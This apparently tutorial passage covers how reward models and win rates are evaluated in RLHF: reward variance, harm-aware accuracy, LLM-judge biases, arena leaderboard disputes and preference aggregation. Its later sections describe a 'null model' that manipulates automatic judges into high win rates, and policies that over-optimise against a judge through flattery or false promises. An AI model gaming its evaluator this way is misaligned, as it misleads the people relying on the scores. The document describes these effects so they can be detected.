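Malik and colleagues also used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training. The table shows six of the 17 results. The last two columns average different tasks, so figures in one can't be compared with figures in the other.

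| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, both datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same family, lower score | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family, poor score | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same family, very poor score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same family, trained on different prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Different starting model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

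The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but training with it barely improved the policy. A reward model that scored 17 points lower produced the best policy. Among the nine reward models that shared the policy's family and prompts, a higher benchmark score didn't help. Their scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but the policies they produced all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor policies, so Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

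RewardBench 2 attributes the worst mismatches between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it to reward models that were built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. It recommends that teams use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own model and data, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

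The difference arises partly because selection does not change the policy. All 16 responses come from the original assistant, and the reward model only has to rank the best one first, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice for selection. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter.

### Why accurate scores can train slowly

PPO and similar algorithms are policy-gradient methods. At each step, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's score with the average. It makes responses that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely, by amounts that depend on the distance from the average. If the scores are all nearly equal, the policy hardly changes.

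Suppose the assistant writes four replies to the panicking speaker, and we list them in the order people would rank them, from worst to best. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. It ranks all six pairs correctly, but scores the best reply only 0.015 above the average. Another scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. It ranks the middle two in the wrong order, so it gets five of the six pairs right (83%), but it scores the best reply 0.475 above the average. The less accurate reward model therefore pushes the policy toward the best reply about 30 times as hard.

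Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10.

Training also can't pick up speed quickly after a slow start. The proof shows that when variance is low, the slope of the objective is close to zero, and the higher-order terms that could make it steeper are also small. In a simplified setting, Razin and colleagues show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it scores one very good response far above the rest.

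In the four-reply example, the team could raise the variance of the first reward model's scores just by multiplying them by 30, so researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance. Even then, a reward model can have low variance on the policy's replies if it uses most of its range to separate gibberish from sensible English and very little to separate good advice from better advice, because the policy writes no gibberish.

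Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for people's true preferences. One of the tested reward models ranked every pair exactly as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had compressed its scores so that its variance was only 0.111. The others had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly on the policy's own responses. The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the others.

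After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the researchers deliberately included an accurate but slow reward model they had built. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940.

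High variance is also risky, because it makes the policy change quickly whether or not the change is an improvement. In another experiment, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. In the main experiment, too, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models than under ArmoRM itself, and with long training it could fall. A fast but inaccurate reward model may therefore have an advantage only in short training runs.

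Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one assistant may be a poor choice for another. Suppose the team's reward model distinguishes warm replies from blunt ones well, but little else. Its scores will have high variance for the current assistant, which writes both. Once the assistant is nearly always warm, its replies get similar scores and training stalls, although the reward model's accuracy on the old test pairs hasn't changed.

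### Errors that do no harm

If accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts all errors equally, the obvious remedy is to count only the harmful ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies these errors by tracking how training shifts probability between responses.

In the simplest version of their theory, the upward push on a response is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's current average. Giving a bad response too high a score therefore makes little difference if the score is still below the average, because training will generally make the response rarer anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, but only for a limited time. In the proof, the starting probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training gets longer,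 so a rare flaw that is harmless in a short run may cause harm in a long one.

A reward model's error can even help, by keeping the policy away from responses that are merely decent. Suppose the policy writes an excellent reply 1% of the time, a decent but generic one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise. Their true values are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The excellent reply has an advantage of 1.62 and the generic one 1.42, but the generic reply is 20 times as common, so it has about 17 times as much influence on the training update. The policy soon writes the generic reply nearly every time. By then the average is close to 0.8, and progress almost stops because the excellent reply is very rare and has only a small advantage.

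If the reward model wrongly gives the generic reply −1 as well, only the excellent reply scores above the average, so the policy moves straight toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the excellent reply is initially rare enough. The proof assumes a single prompt and unrelated responses. In a real language model, learning to write the generic reply might also make the excellent one more likely, and the researchers show that this kind of similarity can remove the trap.

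They found a related effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to obey two formatting rules at once. If the model already obeyed one rule much more often than the other, giving half marks for a single rule could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving marks only for obeying both could lead it to learn both. The effect didn't appear with every pair of rules.

From this analysis the researchers derive a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

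the larger of (score of chosen response, V) > score of rejected response

where V is the average score of the responses that the policy currently writes to that prompt. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.3 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts an error. If V is 0.6, harm-aware accuracy forgives it, because training would push the policy away from both responses. If V is 0.2, the error still counts.

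To estimate V, the team has to sample responses from its policy and score them, which takes little compute compared with a training run. If the test pairs came from much weaker models than this policy, most rejected responses would fall below V, and the measure would count almost none of the reward model's mistakes.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and again used ArmoRM as the stand-in for true preferences. They tested how well each measure predicted which reward model would improve the policy most. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the true gain than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving less weight to responses that the policy was unlikely to write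 didn't consistently help.

Even with the improvement, the correlation was below 0.4 in every case, and in some settings it was negative. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.4 means the measure ranks two reward models in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is too weak to choose a reward model on its own. Harm-aware accuracy might help a team discard a few candidates, but the team would still have to test the rest.

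### Testing a reward model on a small scale

The most reliable way to find out how a reward model affects an assistant is to use it on one briefly and have someone else judge the result. The team can begin without any training, by taking 1,000 recent prompts and having the current assistant write 64 responses to each. That makes 64,000 responses, less than 1% of the number of conversations the assistant handles in a day.

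The team can use the same responses to measure the reward variance on each prompt and see whether the scores are bunched together. It can then take the highest-scoring of N responses, for N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and ask an independent judge to compare each one with a randomly chosen response. If the reward model's score keeps rising with N but the judge's preference for the highest-scoring responses levels off or falls, the reward model is already rewarding something other than quality.

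The team should also read the replies the reward model scores highest and count which features are more common in them than in random replies. A promise that appears in 5% of random replies and 56% of the highest-scoring ones is easy to notice, even if nobody thought to test for it. If the team is training the assistant to be warmer, emojis, flattery and agreement with false claims are worth counting.

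The RewardBench 2 results show that a reward model can pass this test and still do badly in reinforcement learning, so each surviving candidate needs a short training run with the starting policy, prompts and algorithm that the team intends to use at full scale. The team saves a copy of the policy at regular intervals and has the judge compare each copy with the starting version. It should also test every copy on questions with known answers, because a policy can improve at conversation while getting worse at other tasks. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, the policy's score on a test of everyday requests rose from 72.8 to 84.3 while its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

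A short run won't reveal over-optimisation that appears only later. The team can continue one run well past the planned stopping point to see when the judge's verdict starts to worsen, then stop the real run before that point.

The judge must be one that the policy wasn't trained against. A second reward model trained on the same labels would probably share the first one's mistakes, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model they were built on. People are the safest judges, although a confident promise can fool them too. Most of the experiments described here used a reward model in place of people, so they show how well one model's preferences can be recovered from another's, which may be easier than recovering those of real users.

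The team will have few human comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of the new policy's win rate is about 2.2 percentage points. If the team tries 20 equally useless reward models and tests each on its own 500 comparisons, the best one will appear to win about 54% of the time by chance. Choosing a reward model this way overfits to the human comparisons. The team should therefore set aside some prompts and some human comparisons, and use them only once, to test the reward model it has chosen.

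## Measuring a win rate: baseline, judge and prompts

Once the team has trained a warmer candidate, it can test directly whether people prefer the new assistant's replies to the old one's. The result is a win rate, a single percentage that applies only to the baseline, judge and set of prompts used. A candidate can win with one combination of these and lose with another.

### From verdicts to a percentage

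Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate through three random draws: a prompt, a response from the candidate and a response from the baseline. For each draw there is some probability that a person prefers the candidate's response, and

win rate = the average of P(candidate's response preferred to baseline's), over prompts and over both models' responses

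Suppose 69% of people prefer the candidate's reply when the user is the panicking speaker, and 40% prefer it when the user wants to know a tax deadline. If the two requests are equally common, the win rate is 54.5%. Nobody knows these percentages in practice, so the team collects one verdict on each of many prompts and reports the share of wins.

Ties usually count as half a win. With 380 wins, 300 ties and 320 losses, the win rate is 53%. Some teams drop the ties instead, which gives 380 out of 700, or 54.3%, so anyone publishing a win rate should state which rule they used.

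The order of the two responses also matters, because some judges favour whichever they read first. If a judge picks the first response 55% of the time regardless of quality, a candidate that always appears first will seem to win 55% of comparisons with an identical model. With human judges, the team randomises the order. A language model can judge each pair twice, once in each order. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept a verdict only if the model gave it both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This rule removes the advantage of coming first, but a judge with a strong position bias will produce mostly ties and pull every win rate toward 50%.

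The standard error follows the same formula as for preference accuracy. For a 53% win rate on 1,000 comparisons without ties, it is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 56%, and the candidate may be no better than the current version. Ties narrow the interval slightly, to about 2.6 points either side in the example above. An interval of one point either side would take about 9,600 comparisons without ties. If the team samples several responses to each prompt, it should calculate the error from each prompt's average.

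Public leaderboards often convert win rates to Elo points, a scale from chess. The gap between two models is

400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, and 53% to about 21. At a gap of 70 points, the weaker model still wins two comparisons in five.

### The previous version, an outside model or a pool

The obvious baseline is the version the team already runs, because users will keep that version if the team rejects the candidate. Nie and colleagues compared each new model with its predecessor before they launched Meta's chat characters to the public. In interactive chats, annotators chose at every turn between one reply from each model. The conversation then continued with one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of the annotator's choice, so that the history didn't favour either model.

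Versions 2 to 7 won between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons. Gains this small are hard to tell from chance. A team needs about 1,500 comparisons before the 95% interval around a 52.5% win rate excludes 50%, and about 240,000 for a win rate of 50.2%. The reward models favored the same versions more often than people did, with win rates of 53.6% to 57.6%.

Comparing successive versions with a fixed outside model can show whether small gains add up. Against GPT-4o, version 3 won 37.4% of human comparisons and version 7 won 46.2%. On the Elo scale, the deficit shrank from about 90 points to about 27. That is a gain of about 16 points per version, equivalent to beating the predecessor 52.3% of the time. This roughly agrees with the direct comparisons, where it falls near the top of the range that annotators gave. But the direct comparisons could not show that people still slightly preferred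 GPT-4o's replies to those of the last version before launch, which had improved on a long line of predecessors.

An outside baseline is a poor choice if it is much weaker than the models the team wants to compare. Suppose the current version beats an old model 95% of the time, and the candidate would beat the current version 53% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the candidate will beat the old model about 95.5% of the time, so its three-point lead shrinks to half a point. To see the improvement as clearly as in a direct comparison, the team would need about 11 times as many prompts, each with verdicts on two models instead of one.

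A baseline that is too strong causes the same problem. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair among 22 models on 750 prompts, using five language models as judges. They then ranked the models using only comparisons with a single baseline, and checked how closely that ranking matched the one from all the pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. With the weak Llama 4 Maverick as baseline, it was 0.827. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so its results on those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of the others was better.

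Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any baseline. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a test needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Getting that many takes about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, but the benchmark has only 750.

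They advise against using an outside baseline when there are three models or fewer, or when a natural baseline exists. For the team deciding whether to replace its current version, that version is the natural baseline, so the main result should be a direct comparison with it. The team could add an outside model every few releases to check whether a series of narrow wins has added up to a meaningful improvement.

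### When each version beats the last and nothing improves

A series of wins can even lead back to where it started. Suppose three equal groups of users rank three versions of the assistant as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each version therefore beats the next 67% of the time. A team that replaced C with B, then B with A, then A with C would record three clear wins of 120 Elo points each, but its users would be back on the version they started with.

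Elo ratings can't represent this, because each model gets a single number and those numbers determine every predicted win rate. As Zhang and Ranganath point out, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula A must beat C about 78% of the time. If the first two win rates are both 67%, A must beat C 80% of the time, but in the example above it does so only 33% of the time.

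Each user in this example has consistent preferences, and the cycle arises only when the team combines them. A single judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge responses from sets of three assistants and counted how often the verdicts on one prompt formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% of prompts when the three assistants differed clearly in quality and 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% of prompts in every set. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably close to guessing on many prompts.

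Most of these contradictions cancelled out over the whole set of prompts. Among 20 assistants, Xu and colleagues found no three where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall, provided the judge saw each pair in both orders. Changing the baseline from Llama 3 70B to Claude 3 Opus still changed the order of some assistants.

Xu and colleagues replace the single baseline with a pool of models. They match every model against every other and use a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the results into ratings. This raised the rank correlation with a public leaderboard of human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Adding a model to a pool of 20 this way takes 20 matches, but they got almost the same ratings with about five by choosing opponents close to the new model's apparent level.

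A pool makes ratings more stable, but it can't remove a real cycle in people's tastes. In the three-group example, it would rate A, B and C as equal, which is reasonable as an average but hides that any replacement would displease a third of users. The team can check for a cycle with little extra work by comparing the candidate with a version from several releases ago as well as with the current one. If the candidate beats the current version but not the old one, the recent wins haven't added up to an overall improvement.

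### Who judges

People's verdicts are the ones the team cares about, but they take weeks to collect. Language models are much quicker, and the 2026 models in one comparison cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts, according to Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*

Such a judge can make errors at random or in one direction. If it contradicts people at random on 30% of pairs, a true win rate of 60% will come out as 54%, which understates the candidate's lead but still identifies the right winner. Errors in one direction are worse. Suppose people are evenly split between two assistants and the judge agrees with them on 80% of pairs, but all its mistakes favour the candidate. It will report a win rate of 70%, so a high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate win rate.

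Lukassen and colleagues tested for position bias by showing the same pairs in both orders to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Swapping the order changed 37% and 21% of the 2024 models' verdicts and at most 6% of the 2026 models', after subtracting the changes that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. Randomising the order has no downside, so it is still worth doing, but position is no longer the main worry with a current general-purpose model.

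**Length and formatting.** Soumik tested five models, most of them from 2025, on pairs of responses with the same content. In some pairs, one response used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In others, padding made one response nearly three times as long as the other. The table shows the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer response minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias.

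| Judge | Toward markdown | Toward the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People like formatting too, but apparently much less than the judges do. Two annotators who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge but GPT-4o chose it on at least 73% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but if it is roughly right, formatting alone can produce an impressive win rate. For example, a candidate might be no better than the baseline but use markdown on 40% of all prompts, while the baseline always writes plain prose. A judge with a score of +0.76 and no ties will pick the formatted response 88% of the time, which makes the candidate's overall win rate 65%. At the two annotators' rate,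 it would be 53%.

The bias toward length seems to have reversed. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded responses, but all five of the 2026 models penalized them, and the better response often no longer won once it was padded. A correction designed for a 2024 judge might therefore make results worse today.

Tone still sways current judges, which is the most worrying result for a team evaluating a warmer assistant. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers to school mathematics and science questions, with one answer clearer than the other. They also used versions of these pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The 2026 models were no more resistant to tone than the older ones. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each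 option without writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the typical decision model picked it 42% of the time, down from 99% without the tone.

These results don't show that automated judges will mark down the warm reply to the panicking speaker. An angry solution to an algebra problem is strange to read, and the rewriting may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Lukassen and colleagues found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which would fit that explanation. But the team has changed the tone of its assistant's replies, and it can't assume that a judge rates tone as its users would.

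Many studies have found that language models favour their own responses when acting as judges. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that this tendency grew with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a model may also prefer its own responses because they are better, or because it is unsure and guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these explanations by having the judge also assess comparable responses from other models. If the judge errs just as often on those, its errors can't come from favouring itself. When the researchers reran four well-known studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant.

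Some bias remained, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family or models that behave like them. This matters most when the candidate and baseline come from different developers, because two versions of the team's own assistant probably resemble an outside judge about equally. The team shouldn't use its current version as the judge, because that version would be comparing its own responses with the candidate's.

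### Correcting the judge

The best-known correction is for length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares an assistant's responses with those of a fixed baseline, and developers found they could raise their scores by making responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a version that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

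As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. The benchmark then removes the part of the prediction due to length and averages what is left. In simplified form, suppose the regression finds

log-odds of a win = 0.1 + 0.5 × (extra length in hundreds of words)

and the candidate's responses are always about 100 words longer. The log-odds are 0.6, which gives a raw win rate of 65%. Setting the extra length to zero leaves 0.1, or 52%. On AlpacaEval the correction raised the correlation with a public ranking based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98.

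The method can fail in this example if every response from the candidate is about 100 words longer, because the regression then has no data on shorter ones and can't separate the effect of length on the judge's preference from the effect of content. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting a model to write some shorter and some longer answers if its own don't vary enough.

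Even a well-estimated length correction rests on the assumption that length has no value in itself. When the shorter answer was just the complete one cut off partway, Soumik's judges correctly picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. If people like the sympathetic opening that makes the warm reply longer, a length correction will remove part of the improvement the team was trying to make.

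Style control extends the same idea to formatting by adding features such as the number of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression. It has the same two problems, so it is best to report both the raw and the corrected win rates. If they differ widely, the team should edit some responses to the same length and format and have people compare them.

Changing the judging procedure can also bring a judge closer to human labels. Soumik had each judge score the responses on several criteria and reason step by step before giving a verdict, then repeat this with the responses in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on 400 pairs rose by 11.5 percentage points. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement, 71.0%, so even the best setup disagreed with the human labels on 29% of pairs.

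None of these measures protects against a model that exploits the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same response to every prompt, using text designed to manipulate the judge. A person would have noticed the repetition after reading two responses, but the null model achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

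An honest team won't enter a null model, but it can accidentally end up with a milder version of the same weakness by over-optimising against the judge. To check for this, it should have people judge a random few hundred of the pairs that the language model has already judged, then compare the two win rates on those pairs. The rate of agreement is less useful because it can hide errors that all favour one side.

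### Which prompts

The win rate is an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts can decide the result. Suppose the warmer candidate wins 60% of comparisons on emotional conversations and 49% on everything else. If emotional conversations make up a tenth of the test, as they do in this team's traffic, the overall win rate is 50.1%. If the test designers cared mainly about warmth and made half the prompts emotional, it is 54.5%. Both figures are correct, but only the first describes what would happen if the team released the candidate to everyone.

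The team should therefore sample from its own recent traffic and, if it deliberately includes more of some topics, weight them back to their real share. Even then, the earlier turns of a stored conversation come from the current version, so the candidate has to continue in a style that isn't its own. Letting annotators chat with both models, as at Meta, partly avoids this, but only half of the history will be the candidate's.

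The main alternative is a public arena such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors bring their own prompts and vote between anonymous chatbots. The operator fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to produce ratings. The judges are human, and the prompts are new every day. But the visitors choose to take part and know they are comparing chatbots, so their prompts and preferences may differ from those of a company's users.

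Arena's ratings also attract publicity, which gives developers a reason to aim for them. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared there in a version that ordinary users couldn't get. Arena's operator later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site covering 2 million votes and 243 models. The team disclosed that several members worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

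Picking the best of many variants can raise a score by luck alone, as with the 20 useless reward models. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the advantage of picking the best variant, which they put at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage but about 50 points from twenty in another.

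A second complaint was about unequal access to data. Developers receive prompts from the battles their models take part in, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic benchmark built from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The data did little to improve its performance on other tasks.

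LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and applied to every developer. It noted that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping error bars, and that the size of the simulated advantage came from a variance the researchers had picked. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which disappear as new votes arrive. It also objected that ArenaHard has 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so gains there don't prove gains on the real site.

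The operator's estimate of the effect of luck seems nearer the truth. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models with that many votes each would be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to the operator's figure. An error of that size can still move a model up several places when ratings are as close together as Singh and colleagues found.

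If the variants really differ, more votes won't remove the winner's advantage, because arena visitors do prefer that variant. LMArena sees it as a benefit that private tests help developers find their best model, but the winner is the model that arena visitors like best, and other users may not share their preference. The ArenaHard experiment suggests that at least some of what a model learns from arena data is specific to arena prompts, although people would have to judge the results to confirm this.

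Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) and the later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let developers test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a model. Neither sets a numerical limit on variants. If a developer then releases one of them, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that announces a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. Arena did not adopt their main recommendation, that every score should be published and none withdrawn.

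For the team with 10 million conversations a day, an arena rating is a useful outside check on how its assistant generally compares with others. It is weak evidence about the warmer candidate, because that candidate's effect depends on how many of the team's own users are anxious, busy or looking for a tax deadline.

### What the win rate captures and leaves out

Zhang and Ranganath argue that the win rate is the only measure that respects preference data, and they prove this from two requirements. First, if there is one prompt and each model only ever gives one response, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the candidate's response. Second, every prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model writes a warm reply 70% of the time and a blunt one 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of the warm reply's score plus 30% of the blunt one's.

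Preference accuracy fails the second requirement because it uses stored pairs of responses that the assistant might rarely write. An average reward-model score meets both requirements only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A cycle like the one among A, B and C violates that model, but the win rate against a stated baseline is still well defined.

The proof allows any increasing transformation of each preference probability before averaging, and the choice of transformation can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while another has a 95% chance on half the prompts and 25% on the rest. Both have an ordinary win rate of 60%. If the team averages log-odds instead, the second candidate scores 0.92 and the first 0.41, because log-odds give extra weight to near-unanimous preferences. The team can't tell from preference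 data which average is better, but the ordinary win rate is easier to understand.

The theorem also doesn't show that preference data contains everything a developer should care about. A win rate counts how often a response wins, not by how much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used judges that gave graded verdicts, from 2 for a clear win to −2 for a clear loss. Suppose the warmer candidate wins slightly (a grade of 1) on 60 of 100 prompts and loses clearly on the other 40. Its win rate is 60% and it leads by 70 Elo points, but its average grade is −0.2.

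Grades also provide more information per comparison. In a simulation by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a test that used the size of each win needed 930 prompts to detect a small difference between two models, while a test that only counted wins needed 1,143. But nobody knows whether a clear loss is twice as bad as a slight one.

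## Reporting results when users disagree

Suppose the team could measure how much each preference matters. It finds that 70% of users prefer response X, which benefits them by 1 unit more than response Y, and the other 30% prefer Y, which benefits them by 5 units more than X. X wins 70% of comparisons, but Y gives users 0.8 units more benefit on average (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1).

If the minority cared only as much as the majority, the win rate would still be 70%, and X would be better on average by 0.4 units. Y is better on average only if the minority's preference is worth more than about 2.3 units. A team that records only one choice from each person can't distinguish these cases, however many people it asks.

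### What choices reveal about strength

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that for any method that turns comparisons into a single ranking, some population's average benefit gives a different ranking, even with unlimited comparisons. In the 70/30 example, a minority that cares 5 units makes the same choices as one that cares 1 unit, so the method must rank X and Y the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

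Real people are less consistent than the people in this example, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a user with a 1-unit preference for X picks it 73% of the time, while a user with a 5-unit preference for Y picks it more than 99% of the time. X then wins 51% of comparisons instead of 70%. If people choose so carelessly that each unit counts for a tenth as much, X wins only 48%, and Y, the more beneficial response, wins more often. Careful annotators therefore give the team a more misleading answer here than careless ones. But the formula levels off for strong preferences, so a 50-unit preference would produce almost the same choices as a 5-unit one.

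The team can also ask people how strongly they prefer one response to the other. In the MultiPref dataset, four annotators judged each pair and said whether their preferred response was slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses these answers to separate conflicts from near-ties. It counts a pair as diverging only if the annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. But people may differ in what they mean by "slightly" and "significantly", and those who know their answers steer the assistant have a reason to exaggerate. It's safer to report strength beside the win rate than to multiply them into a single score.

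### What one reward model does with mixed tastes

Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which is the Borda rule from the first section. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this using the fact that fitting adjusts each response's score until the wins the formula predicts for it match the wins it actually got. The formula predicts more wins for one response than another only if its score is higher, so a response that won more often must end up with a higher score. The proof assumes that every pair comes up equally often and that the reward model can give any response any score.

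The same count is also the average, across users, of the share of responses that each user likes less than this one. Moving from the 90th percentile of a user's preferences to the top therefore adds ten percentage points to that user's share, however much the difference matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the assistant with a reward model based on users' choices makes it mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but the students who need the money may never hear of it.

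The Borda ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. It is most likely to fail when a response matters little to most people and a great deal to a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to strong feelings is also risky, because the assistant would then cater to whoever held the most extreme preferences.

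### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as

best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the trained policy

in the population where this ratio is worst. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the benefit that was possible. Each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and a number c (β in the original) sets how reliably people choose what benefits them more. At c = 5, someone who gets 1 from one response and 0 from another picks the first 99.3% of the time.

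The table gives the results for large c and unlimited comparisons. The last column applies when the team limits how far the policy can move from its starting version, as most teams do in some form.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about c/2 | at least about c/2 |
| Nash learning | about c/2 | about c/2 |
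| RLHF | between about c and c²/4 | can grow exponentially with c |

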